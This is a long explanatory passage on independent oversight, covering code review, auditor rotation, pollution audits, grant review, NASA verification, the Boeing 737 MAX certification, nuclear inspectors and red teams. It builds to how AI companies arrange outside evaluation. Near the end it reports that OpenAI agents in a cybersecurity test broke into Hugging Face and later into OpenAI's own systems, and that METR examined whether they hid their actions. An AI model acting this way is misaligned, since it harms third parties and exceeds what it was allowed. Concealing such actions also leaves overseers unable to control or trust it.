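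Reviewers could sometimes tell who had written a change even when the author's name was hidden. In ordinary reviews, which are mostly between members of the same team, they correctly named the author 77% of the time, usually by recognising the part of the code or the nature of the change. In readability reviews, where Google assigns a certified reviewer at random from a queue, they did so only 5% of the time. A reviewer who knows a system well will often know who works on it, so a company can't easily find someone within one team who knows the system but not the people who work on it.

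After adjusting for differences between the groups, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no significant difference in the time spent on each review. To assess quality, they looked at rollbacks, in which someone later withdraws a change from the main code. The rate of rollbacks did not change significantly when names were hidden. In the control group it rose very slightly during the experiment, for no obvious reason.

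A rollback is only a rough sign of an escaped defect, because many defects never lead to one. The experiment was also a weak test of what happens when reviewers don't know whose work they are reading, because they recognised so many authors. It does show that Google could remove authors' names without any visible loss of quality.

The engineers' own accounts suggest that knowing who wrote a change can both help and harm a review. When asked for the main benefit of hiding authors' names, about a third of those who answered said they had reviewed more thoroughly because they couldn't rely on the author's expertise or reputation. One admitted being more willing to approve a change from someone they trusted, even without fully understanding it. When asked for the main drawback, nearly half mentioned missing context, such as the reason for the change, how urgent it was or how well the author knew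 that code. Much of this context could go in the written description of the change, where any reviewer could read it.

Little evidence suggests that reviewers generally go easier on experienced authors. In the Chromium OS model, the author's coding experience had no significant effect on whether reviewers caught a defect. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that Kononenko and colleagues found no effect of the author's experience on review quality at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. We can't infer much about friendship or rank from either result, because two authors with the same experience can differ greatly in both.

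### The cost of always choosing the expert

If knowing the file is so useful, a company might send every change to whoever knows the file best. Some *reviewer recommendation systems*, programs that suggest who should review a change, do roughly this. A simple one counts each developer's past reviews of the affected files and suggests whoever has done the most.

Review work is already unevenly spread. In *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) studied five large open-source projects, including Kubernetes and the programming language Rust, and found that a fifth of the reviewers did about 80% of the reviews. The median reviewer took part in one or two reviews a week, while the busiest 5% took part in at least 11 to 24, depending on the project. Kononenko and colleagues reported a similar range for Mozilla's top reviewers,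 11 to 20 a week.

Hajari and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the projects had followed different recommendation systems. For each of more than 80,000 reviews, they picked one of the actual reviewers at random and replaced that person with the system's first choice. The simulation then credited the replacement with knowing the files, which affected later recommendations. They compared each system with the real history on three measures:

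- *Knowledge of the files* is the share of the files in a change that at least one reviewer had changed or reviewed before.
- *Concentration of work* is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is zero if everyone does the same number of reviews and approaches one if a single person does them all.
- *Files at risk* are those that at most one active developer has ever changed or reviewed, so that the project could lose all knowledge of them if one person left.

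The table gives the average change across the five projects.

| Who the system picks | Knowledge of the files | Concentration of work | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has done most reviews of the files | +14.6% | +7.3% | +59.7% |
| Whoever has made most changes to the files | +10.9% | −1.7% | +25.6% |
| Whoever would learn most, if they know at least one of the files | −41.3% | −20.2% | +71.5% |
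| The steadiest and most active contributor who knows at least one of the files | +16.4% | +12.7% | −18.4% |
| An expert with few open reviews (WhoDo) | +7.4% | −11.3% | +45.9% |
| A mixture of methods (SofiaWL) | +3.0% | −12.4% | −27.6% |

Choosing the person who had reviewed the files most often produced more knowledgeable reviewers, but it left far more files dependent on one person. Assigning the reviews to learners instead raised the number of files at risk even further, because many of them soon left the project, and it also greatly reduced the expertise of the reviewers.

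WhoDo, a system from Microsoft, scores developers on their recent work on the files and then lowers the score of anyone who is busy. With the setting that Hajari and colleagues used, a developer with four open reviews needs more than seven times the score of someone with none to rank equally. This penalty spread the work well, but WhoDo often picked people with little commitment to the project.

Hajari and colleagues designed SofiaWL to choose reviewers based on how many developers know the files. If any file is known to two or fewer, it picks someone who would learn from the review and seems likely to stay. Otherwise it uses WhoDo. SofiaWL was the only system they tested that improved all three measures, though it increased reviewers' knowledge of the files by only 3%.

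The simulation leaves out delay and the effect of overwork on review quality, both of which matter to a company. Hajari and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers had trouble finding an available expert, but they assume that every replacement does the review on time. If Paul and colleagues are right that people who review a lot become tired or hurried, a rule that always picks the expert will gradually make the expert a worse reviewer. The simulation also didn't measure defects, so "knowledge of the files" here means only that someone had worked on them before.

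People also learn code by reviewing it. In the five projects, about 80% of files were at risk when only people who had written code in them were counted as knowing them, compared with 33% when reviewers were counted too. A reviewer doesn't learn as much as an author, so the second figure is probably too optimistic. Still, Bosu and colleagues' results suggest that a handful of reviews is enough for most of the improvement in a reviewer's comments.

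The payments company could therefore ask the engineer from the other team to review the next five or so refund changes alongside the owner, ideally without reading the owner's comments first. The engineer would get to know the refund code without having requested or written any of it. The company should expect a lot of questions during these reviews and keep the owner's review as well, because a newcomer is most likely to miss faults that can only be spotted by knowing the rest of the system.

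## How ties to the party under review affect auditors and experts

In code review, people who know a piece of code usually know its author too, so researchers have struggled to separate the effects of knowing each. Ties are easier to study in financial auditing, pollution control and grant review, where records often show who paid whom, who had met before and whose work a reviewer had used.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes an ethics code that accountants in many countries follow, lists five threats to an auditor's judgement. All five could affect the owner of the refund code:

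- *Self-interest* means having something to gain from the result. The owner is tired of clearing failed refunds by hand, and approving the change would end that chore.
- *Self-review* means judging one's own earlier work or decisions. The thirty-second limit was the owner's idea, so the owner would be checking their own reasoning.
- *Advocacy* means promoting the client's position so strongly that one can no longer judge it fairly. An owner who had talked the company into using the agent for refunds would find it awkward to report that the agent's change pays some customers twice.
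- *Familiarity* means a relationship so long or close that the reviewer becomes too sympathetic or too ready to accept the work. After a year of good results from the agent, the owner may only skim what it submits.
- *Intimidation* means pressure, real or perceived. The owner's manager may have promised the shops that the failed refunds will be gone by Friday.

Accountants use "familiarity" to mean a close relationship with the client rather than knowledge of the domain, but the two are hard to separate in practice. When an auditor has worked with a client for too long, the usual remedy is to replace the auditor, and the auditor's knowledge of the client is lost as well. Accountants and regulators have therefore argued for decades about how long an auditor should stay.

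### Should auditors stay or rotate?

When an accounting firm audits a company's accounts, a senior member of the firm, the *audit partner*, leads the work. Some countries require a new partner every few years, some require a new firm, and some require both. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, sets out the arguments about these rules.

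Supporters of auditor rotation think that an auditor who works with the same managers for years comes to trust them too much and keeps repeating the same tests. The auditor also expects future fees from the client and could lose them by refusing to approve doubtful accounting. A new auditor has no past approvals to defend. An outgoing auditor who knows that a successor will soon review the files also has a reason to do the final year's work well.

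Opponents reply that a new auditor needs time to understand the business and may miss serious errors in the meantime. An auditor who has to leave soon also has less reason to learn about the client, since much of that knowledge is useless elsewhere. Changing only the partner loses less knowledge, because the rest of the team can stay. But the new partner may be reluctant to criticise a colleague from the same firm.

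The United States requires audit partners to rotate, but not audit firms. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must both leave after five years and stay away for another five, as Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) explain in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors, raised the idea of rotating firms in 2011. Most of the 684 letters it received opposed the idea, and the board never formally proposed it.

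Since June 2016, the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit partners at least every seven years and audit firms at least every ten. A company can extend the ten years to twenty if it invites other firms to bid for the work, according to Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*.

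### What research on tenure has found

Florio reviewed 128 studies of mandatory rotation published between 2000 and 2022. Of these, 43 had results in favour of rotation, 41 against, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. Of the 92 studies on audit quality, 32 found an improvement, 29 a decline, 22 no substantial effect and 9 mixed results. These counts give weak and strong studies equal weight, but the split is a good reason not to rely on any single result.

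Some of the disagreement is about method. Of the 80 studies that looked only at rotating audit firms, 52 came from countries that had never required rotation. Many of these, especially in the US, inferred what a rotation rule would do by comparing clients that had kept their auditor for a long time with clients that had not. They tended to find better audits in the longer relationships. Studies from countries that did require firms to rotate, such as Italy and Brazil, mostly found a benefit or no effect. In South Korea and Indonesia, however, audit quality fell under firm rotation and improved after the rule ended.

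Comparing long audit relationships with short ones creates a selection problem, because companies don't change auditors at random. Suppose that 100 companies keep orderly books and 2% of their audits go wrong each year. Another 100 companies keep messy books, have 10% of their audits go wrong each year, and all change auditors after three years. In the first three years of these relationships, 6% of audits go wrong on average. By the tenth year, only the orderly companies still have the same auditor, and 2% of audits go wrong. The failure rate falls by two thirds only because the messy companies have left the group, so crediting the drop to long tenure would be a mistake.

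Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, found that long auditor-client relationships differed from short ones from the start, in ways related to audit quality. When they compared each pair of auditor and client with itself over time, they found no evidence that quality changed with tenure.

A bad audit can also cut a relationship short. Gipper and colleagues looked at US audit partners who left a client before their five years were up, without a visible reason such as retirement or promotion. These departures were more likely when the client had corrected its published accounts or the regulator had found fault with the audit. Such cases would make short tenure look like the cause of poor audits in a simple comparison.

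Gipper and colleagues used confidential records from the PCAOB on more than 3,300 clients of six large accounting firms from 2008 to 2014, when US firms did not have to publish their partners' names. The records included 3,852 changes of partner. The researchers' measures of audit quality included the size of unusual accounting adjustments, corrections to published accounts, warnings about weak internal controls, and inspection findings.

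On average, audits got no worse as partners approached the five-year limit, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. The one exception was that clients announced more corrections to their accounts in the first two years after a change of partner, perhaps because the new partner had found old mistakes. The sample was large enough to detect quite small effects, such as a change in accounting adjustments of 0.07% of the client's total assets per year of tenure.

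New partners did have something to learn, though. Audit hours jumped in a partner's first year and then fell, while fees dropped in the first year and rose afterwards. At large clients, the next partner seems to have shadowed the outgoing one before taking over. Gipper and colleagues suggest that accounting firms put in extra work to keep quality from falling. A company that rotates its code reviewers without giving the new ones extra time can't count on the same result.

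Bigger changes had clearer effects. When a client switched to a different accounting firm, the new firm was more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's internal controls, which suggests a fresh look helped. The regulator was also more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit, which suggests the auditors didn't yet know the client well enough. But such switches happened in only 2.3% of cases each year, and a company that changes its accounting firm may already be in trouble.

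Other studies disagree about how partner tenure affects audits. Gipper and colleagues list earlier work in which Carey and Simnett found that audits got worse with longer partner tenure, Chen, Lin and Lin found that they got better, and Chi and Huang found that they improved and then declined. Horton and colleagues found a clear benefit from new partners in Italy, which had required audit firms to rotate every nine years since 1975 and added a six-year limit for partners in 2006. After a change of partner, accounting-based signs of poor auditing fell by 26% to 36%, and share prices followed reported profits more closely. Changing the firm as well brought no further improvement.

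The Italian data could mean that only the partner matters. Horton and colleagues also consider another explanation, that Italian partners did better work because they knew a rival firm would eventually go through their files. The data can't settle the question because Italy never had partner rotation without firm rotation. There is also evidence against the idea that people work harder when a successor is coming. According to Florio, Winn found that partners moved effort away from planning and testing before they rotated off a client.

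Studies that compare each client with itself over time deserve the most weight, and they suggest that tenure alone makes little difference to US audits. But US law limited every partner in the PCAOB data to five years, so the result may not hold for someone who has reviewed the same team's work for fifteen. Ties could also do harm that the average doesn't show, if the auditor's growing knowledge of the client offsets the effect of growing loyalty. Varying the tie while holding the auditor's knowledge constant helps isolate the tie's effect.

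### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan did roughly this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit. For each audit, an auditor was supposed to visit three times and measure emissions. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who reported to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator.

Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, even though they worked outside the plants, could lose their licence for a false report, and belonged to firms that could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

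In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
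3. Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random 20% of the places where auditors had taken readings and measured the same pollutants again. The auditors knew these *backchecks* were possible but not when they would happen. Half took place within ten days of the audit. The colleges never audited these plants themselves.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

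The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges backcheck some of these plants, without warning the auditors, so they could compare the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, compared with 59% in the backchecks. In the auditors' reports, 73% of the readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% were in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

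Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run more cleanly that day, so part of the gap may have been real. But that wouldn't easily explain why so many readings were just under the limit, and the low price of an audit also suggests that auditors were making numbers up.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some auditors still skewed their results. For particles, 39% of their readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks at the same group of plants.

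The auditors already knew how to measure pollution. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant hadn't chosen or paid it. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come from better auditors joining the new system. How much more accurate the same firms became is less certain, because far fewer of their readings had a backcheck to compare with. The improvement in accuracy was somewhat smaller and could have been due to chance.

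Average pollution was also lower at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because there were too few plants to test them separately, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers also expected some of the changes to do little alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with backchecks. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could collect the higher fee and keep inventing results.

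There is some further evidence on two of the four changes:

| Change | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None |
| Flat pay from a central fund | None |
| Backchecks | At plants under the old system, auditors became more accurate after a recent backcheck of one of their clients. The researchers call this tentative. |
| Pay for accuracy | Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, compared with plants under the old system. The timing was not random, so something else could have changed at the same moment. |

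A company therefore can't conclude from Gujarat that paying reviewers from a different budget would be enough. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors. The new system cost about $1,300 per plant. The researchers put the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, though they stress this is a rough estimate.

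Software engineers rarely pay each other for approvals, so their ties are usually much weaker. But an engineer who can choose which colleague approves a change has some of the freedom that the plants had. Colleagues who approve quickly will get more requests, and careful reviewers can stop getting them even if nobody intends any harm. To apply the combination that worked in Gujarat, the refund engineer's company could have someone else choose the reviewer, set aside enough time for the review, and have a third person reread a random sample of approved changes.

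### Auditors who return to the same factory

Many international companies pay for audits of their suppliers' factories to check for problems such as unsafe buildings, unpaid overtime and child labour. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, which fits the evidence from Gujarat.

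Teams with more training and experience reported more violations, so general auditing skill seemed to help, but having visited the same factory before seemed to hurt. At Microsoft, by contrast, Bosu and colleagues found that people made far more useful comments on a file once they had reviewed it before.

The two results may be compatible. Someone who returns to a file mainly learns about the code, but an auditor who returns to a factory also gets to know its managers, who may be friendly, and the auditor may want to be invited back. Or returning may not have made the audits less accurate. Nobody backchecked the factories, so returning auditors might have reported fewer violations because the factories had fixed the earlier ones.

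For the refund code, it would make sense to let a reviewer return often enough to learn the system, but to have someone new check a few of the same changes. If the newcomer keeps finding faults that the regular reviewer accepted, the company has a reason to change reviewers, regardless of how long the regular one has served.

### Experts who favour their own field

Working in the same field can create a tie even without money or friendship. A scientist who has spent twenty years on one kind of cell may sincerely believe that research on it is more important than other research. The people best able to judge a piece of work are those who do similar work, but they can also favour it because it resembles their own, as AI models sometimes do.

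Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured both effects at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of scientists score NIH grant applications, and the agency funds them almost strictly in order of score until the money runs out.

The two effects should leave different patterns. A biased reviewer raises the chances of every applicant in the reviewer's field, good or bad. A better-informed reviewer raises the chances of good applicants and lowers those of weak ones. With invented figures, the chance of getting a grant might look like this:

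| The committee has | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer from the applicant's field | 10% | 20% |
| A reviewer who is biased but no better informed | 15% | 25% |
| A reviewer who is better informed but unbiased | 5% | 25% |
| A reviewer who is both | 10% | 30% |

In the last row, the two effects cancel out for the weak application and add up for the strong one. The average success rate alone, which rises from 15% to 20%, would show the bias but hide the expertise. To separate the two effects, Li needed to know how good each application was, including the ones the NIH had rejected.

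An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains how Li measured the quality of almost 100,000 grant applications. The grants require so much preliminary work that applicants have often nearly finished the research when they apply, and they tend to publish it even if they don't get the money. Li matched the titles of applications to papers by the same applicant, using only papers that appeared too soon after the committee's decision for the grant to have affected them. She measured quality by how often other scientists later cited those papers.

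Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists get cited more, so having many close reviewers could just be a sign of quality. Each committee has permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones. The two groups have similar scientific qualifications, but the permanent members have more influence. To account for quality, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent.

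According to Li's draft, each additional permanent committee member who was close to an applicant raised that applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in quality would. Committees were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones when at least one permanent member was close to the applicant. The correlation Li used to measure this was more than 50% higher for those applicants.

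Expertise mattered slightly more than bias. In the draft, Li estimated that treating close applicants like any others would remove both the favouritism and the extra knowledge, and would lower the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's summary of the published article, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), gives a figure of about 3%. In the article, Li writes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, meaning that they are at least as large.

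Citations are a convenient but not neutral measure of quality. A reviewer who has cited an applicant before may do so again, and so may colleagues who share the reviewer's tastes. Some of what looks like skill at recognising good research could therefore be skill at predicting what the field will like. Li also told the American Economic Association that if reviewers favour their own fields, young scientists from outside the established networks may decide not to enter a field at all, a harm that average quality doesn't capture.

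The size of this effect can't be carried over to code review. A grant committee tries to pick the best of many proposals, so an expert who recognises an excellent one adds a lot. Someone checking a refund change has to notice a fault, and a 3% improvement in research can't be converted into a miss rate. The grant reviewers' ties were also fairly weak. Citing a paper mostly shows knowledge of the subject, and the reviewers didn't depend on the applicants for their income, whereas Gujarat's auditors had depended on the plants for theirs. The refund engineer, who asked for the change and wants it to go live, has a stronger tie than the grant reviewers but a weaker one than the auditors.

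The committees' procedure also limits the influence of any one biased expert. Up to three assigned reviewers present their opinions of an application, the whole committee discusses it, and then every member scores it anonymously. The final score is the average, so an expert can share their knowledge with everyone but directly controls only one score among many. Similarly, a software team could have the refund engineer explain which shops are in the EU and what the checkout page asks customers, then have someone who hadn't asked for the change decide whether to approve it.

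## How far outside the team to place a reviewer

The reviewer who approves the refund change in the owner's place could be a colleague, a member of a separate review office in the same company, an inspector who works in the building but answers to somebody else, or an outside body such as a regulator. A more distant reviewer is under less pressure to approve, but usually knows less about the system or has less access to it.

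| Where the reviewer sits | Knowledge and access lost | Pressure removed | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague on another team | Little: can open the code and ask the owner | Having requested or built the change | Shared managers and deadlines, and a wish to stay on good terms |
| Separate internal office | Daily contact with the system; hears of changes late and mostly through documents | The owner's manager cannot hurry or overrule the review | Top managers set the office's budget and can close it |
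| Inspector on site who reports elsewhere | Has not built or run the system, so may not know why it works as it does | The company controls neither pay nor promotion | Daily contact can turn into loyalty |
| Outside body | Sees what it knows to ask for, or what the company chooses to show | Nearly all the company's internal pressures | May depend on the company for access, and sometimes for fees |

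A reviewer from outside the team may lack both knowledge of the work and access to its records, and these are separate problems. They can learn the refund rules by reading them, but only the company can show the reviewer how banks have replied to past refund requests. An outside inspector who works in the building and is allowed to open any file may therefore see more than an internal office that works from documents.

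### Three kinds of independence in an engineering standard

Engineers use *verification* for checking that a product meets its requirements and *validation* for checking that it does what its users need. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publishes a standard for both, IEEE 1012, which IEEE (2024) most recently revised to cover systems, software and hardware. As NASA's *IV&V Overview* explains, the standard divides a reviewer's independence into three parts:

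- *Technical independence* means that the reviewers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. They should also use their own tools where they can, since a faulty tool could hide the same error from them and the developers.
- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation runs the review. It decides what to examine and how, and it can report its findings without the developers' permission.
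- *Financial independence* means that the developers do not control the review's budget, so they can't end an awkward review by moving its money elsewhere.

The engineer from the other team has technical independence from the refund change. But if the refund team's manager can tell that engineer to look only at the error messages and finish by Friday, the engineer lacks managerial independence. An outside auditor whose fee comes from the refund team's budget lacks financial independence, as did the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

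Earlier editions of IEEE 1012 ranked common verification arrangements by how much of each kind of independence they offer. "Classical" verification has all three kinds in full. "Embedded" verification has the least independence, because the reviewers come from the development organisation and work beside the developers. AI companies now use "embedded evaluators" for outsiders who work inside the company, so the same word can describe very different degrees of independence.

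The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call independence the most misunderstood feature of this kind of review and describe it as freedom to work without interference. They also warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut verification when the software most needs it. A review team could have all three kinds of independence and still be prone to the same mistakes as the developers, as happened with the separately written missile programs.

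### NASA's separate office

NASA founded its Independent Verification and Validation Program in 1993 in Fairmont, West Virginia, far from the centres that build and launch its spacecraft. According to *Katherine Johnson Independent Verification and Validation Facility*, its founding followed recommendations from the National Research Council and the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*. That commission had found that some of NASA's safety and quality staff reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

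According to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*, a summary of an inspector general's report, NASA's chief engineer selects which projects the office reviews each year, based on how likely their software is to fail and how bad the consequences would be. Engineers who did not develop the software then assess it. Under NASA's software handbook, they should base their conclusions on the project's own development documents, its particular risks and how the software is meant to behave, so the office still needs a lot of information from the developers.

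Under NASA's rules, a project cannot simply opt out of part of the review. When it wants to adapt the requirements, the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance must protect the office's independence, because a smaller scope could leave out the part most likely to contain a fault.

SpaceNews gives one example of a flaw the office caught, in a shuttle mission's automatic-restart software. Such cases show that the office finds faults the developers missed, but they don't show what share of faults it misses. Comparing the projects it reviews with those it doesn't would be misleading, because NASA gives it the riskiest ones, much as software teams give their hardest changes to experts.

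Separation on an organisation chart can also be weaker than it looks. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the investigation board found that the shuttle programme was paying for much of the safety work meant to check it. The board recommended a technical authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

Headquarters can still close an internal office. In August 2026, OpenAI broke up its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. It was the third such group the company had dissolved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The work may have continued elsewhere in the company, but the example shows that a review office has little protection from the executives it might have to criticise.

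### Boeing employees who checked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new airliner meets its safety rules, but for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do many of the checks. The main reason is that Boeing's engineers, for example, understand a Boeing aircraft better than a government engineer who sees it now and then. The FAA has also struggled to hire enough specialists. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the US Senate that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

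The FAA used to appoint the individual Boeing engineers who did checks on its behalf, and it dealt with them directly. From 2009, it delegated the task to Boeing itself, which chose the engineers and had them report to Boeing managers. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did the checks, while the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and many FAA engineers did not know how much it had changed.

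In the *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), regulators from ten countries and territories examined the certification of the 737 MAX. They found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it gave the FAA, and that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's checks were adequate. They also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

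*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

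The people at Boeing knew something the FAA needed to know, but their position gave them reasons to keep quiet, so these findings don't mean that familiarity caused the crashes. The committee also described cases, on the MAX and another Boeing aircraft, in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. A reviewer who works for the regulator can therefore face pressure too.

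In January 2020, a separate committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the delegation system was sound and that it let the FAA concentrate on the most important safety questions, though the committee also recommended improvements. This argument is plausible for routine checks, where both sides understand the design. It is weaker for a new function like MCAS, because a regulator can't tell that a check is routine if nobody has fully explained what the function does.

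Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA approves each new employee whom a manufacturer selects to act for it, and assigns its own specialists to advise them.
- These employees may contact the FAA directly, and the law forbids their supervisors to interfere with their work.
- The FAA can't delegate checks of critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
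- Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

The Act also required an expert panel to review how manufacturers handled delegated work. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made interference less likely. The law had also given the unit's employees a way to reach the regulator. But they were still on Boeing's payroll, and managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs.

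A payments company that lets the refund team certify its own agent's changes faces the same choice on a much smaller scale. The company can still use the team's knowledge if it requires the team to report anything that changes how money moves and has someone outside the team decide which checks the team may do itself.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

In the United States, nuclear inspectors work inside the plants they inspect but are employed by the regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two *resident inspectors* at each site with an operating reactor, and its rules require the plant to give them free office space and immediate access to the site. They walk around the plant, attend meetings, read maintenance records and watch tests. The NRC decides their pay and promotion. Although plants fund most of the NRC through fees, they can't choose their inspectors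 or withhold payment from one they dislike.

The NRC also rotates its inspectors. It has long limited them to seven years at one site, which gives them time to learn a complicated plant while keeping them from spending a whole career with the same managers. The research on auditors gives little reason to think seven years is much better than six or eight. It does suggest that the next inspector will need extra time at the start, ideally with the outgoing inspector still there.

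An inspector can be close to a problem and still not understand it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. A 2004 review by the US Government Accountability Office found that Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors had known about acid deposits but did not recognise how serious they were, partly because of poor training.

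Their agency was also under pressure. It had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection from the end of December 2001 to mid-February, and the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency agreed largely to limit the owner's financial losses. Having the regulator pay the inspector removes the plant's direct hold on the inspector, but the plant's costs can still influence the regulator's decisions.

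### Red teams that are separate and informed

A *red team* is a group assigned to find faults by taking an opponent's view. Armies use red teams to test their own plans, and companies use them to try to break into their own systems. In the refund case, an ordinary reviewer checks whether the code pays customers correctly, while a red team looks for ways a thief could make money from it.

A thief could buy something with a stolen card and add their own card to the same account. Once the bank has cancelled the stolen card, the thief returns the goods. The bank declines the refund, so the agent's new code looks for another card on the account and sends the money to the thief's. To find this attack, the red team has to know that the code searches for another card, but not why the owner thought that was a good idea. Hearing the reason first might make the attack harder to see.

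The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed military practice in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It wanted red teams to be independent of the planners they challenge, but to work with those planners often and have senior leaders' support. It warned that the bureaucracy could capture a red team, or that the team could become so removed from decisions that everyone treated it as a critic on the sidelines. A team could also lose the leaders' confidence by leaking its findings. Micah Zenko reached a similar view in *Red Team* (2015) after interviewing many practitioners. He advised that a team understand how the organisation works but stay outside its usual thinking.

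The US military's Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise showed how an organisation can keep a red team and still lose most of its value. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red team. In the simulation, he sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic surveillance and sank 16 American ships with a sudden missile and small-boat attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what his side could do next, and he gave up his command in protest. They had reasons to restart, since thousands of troops still had other parts of the exercise to practise. But the official report later acknowledged that the restrictions had ended up scripting the outcome. Even with a restart, people could have learned from the first attack if the organisers had reported it as a result of the exercise and not just an interruption.

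Other red teams finish their work, but nobody acts on it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, an FAA red team repeatedly smuggled weapons and mock bombs through airport security. One of its leaders, Bogdan Dzakovic, later complained that the agency had ignored the results. In 2003, the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, reported that an investigation had confirmed gross mismanagement of the team and a substantial danger to the public.

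A company setting up a red team for its agents should therefore decide, before the team starts, who must respond to its findings and by when. The refund engineer can give the team code and explanations, but someone else should decide whether a successful attack counts.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Companies that build AI agents have recently begun to face the same choice about their own oversight. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation and its findings.

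Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI granted access and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the reviewers read were from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour.

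The agreement left out much that an accident investigator would want to know. METR did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including what in training caused the problem, could take weeks or months.

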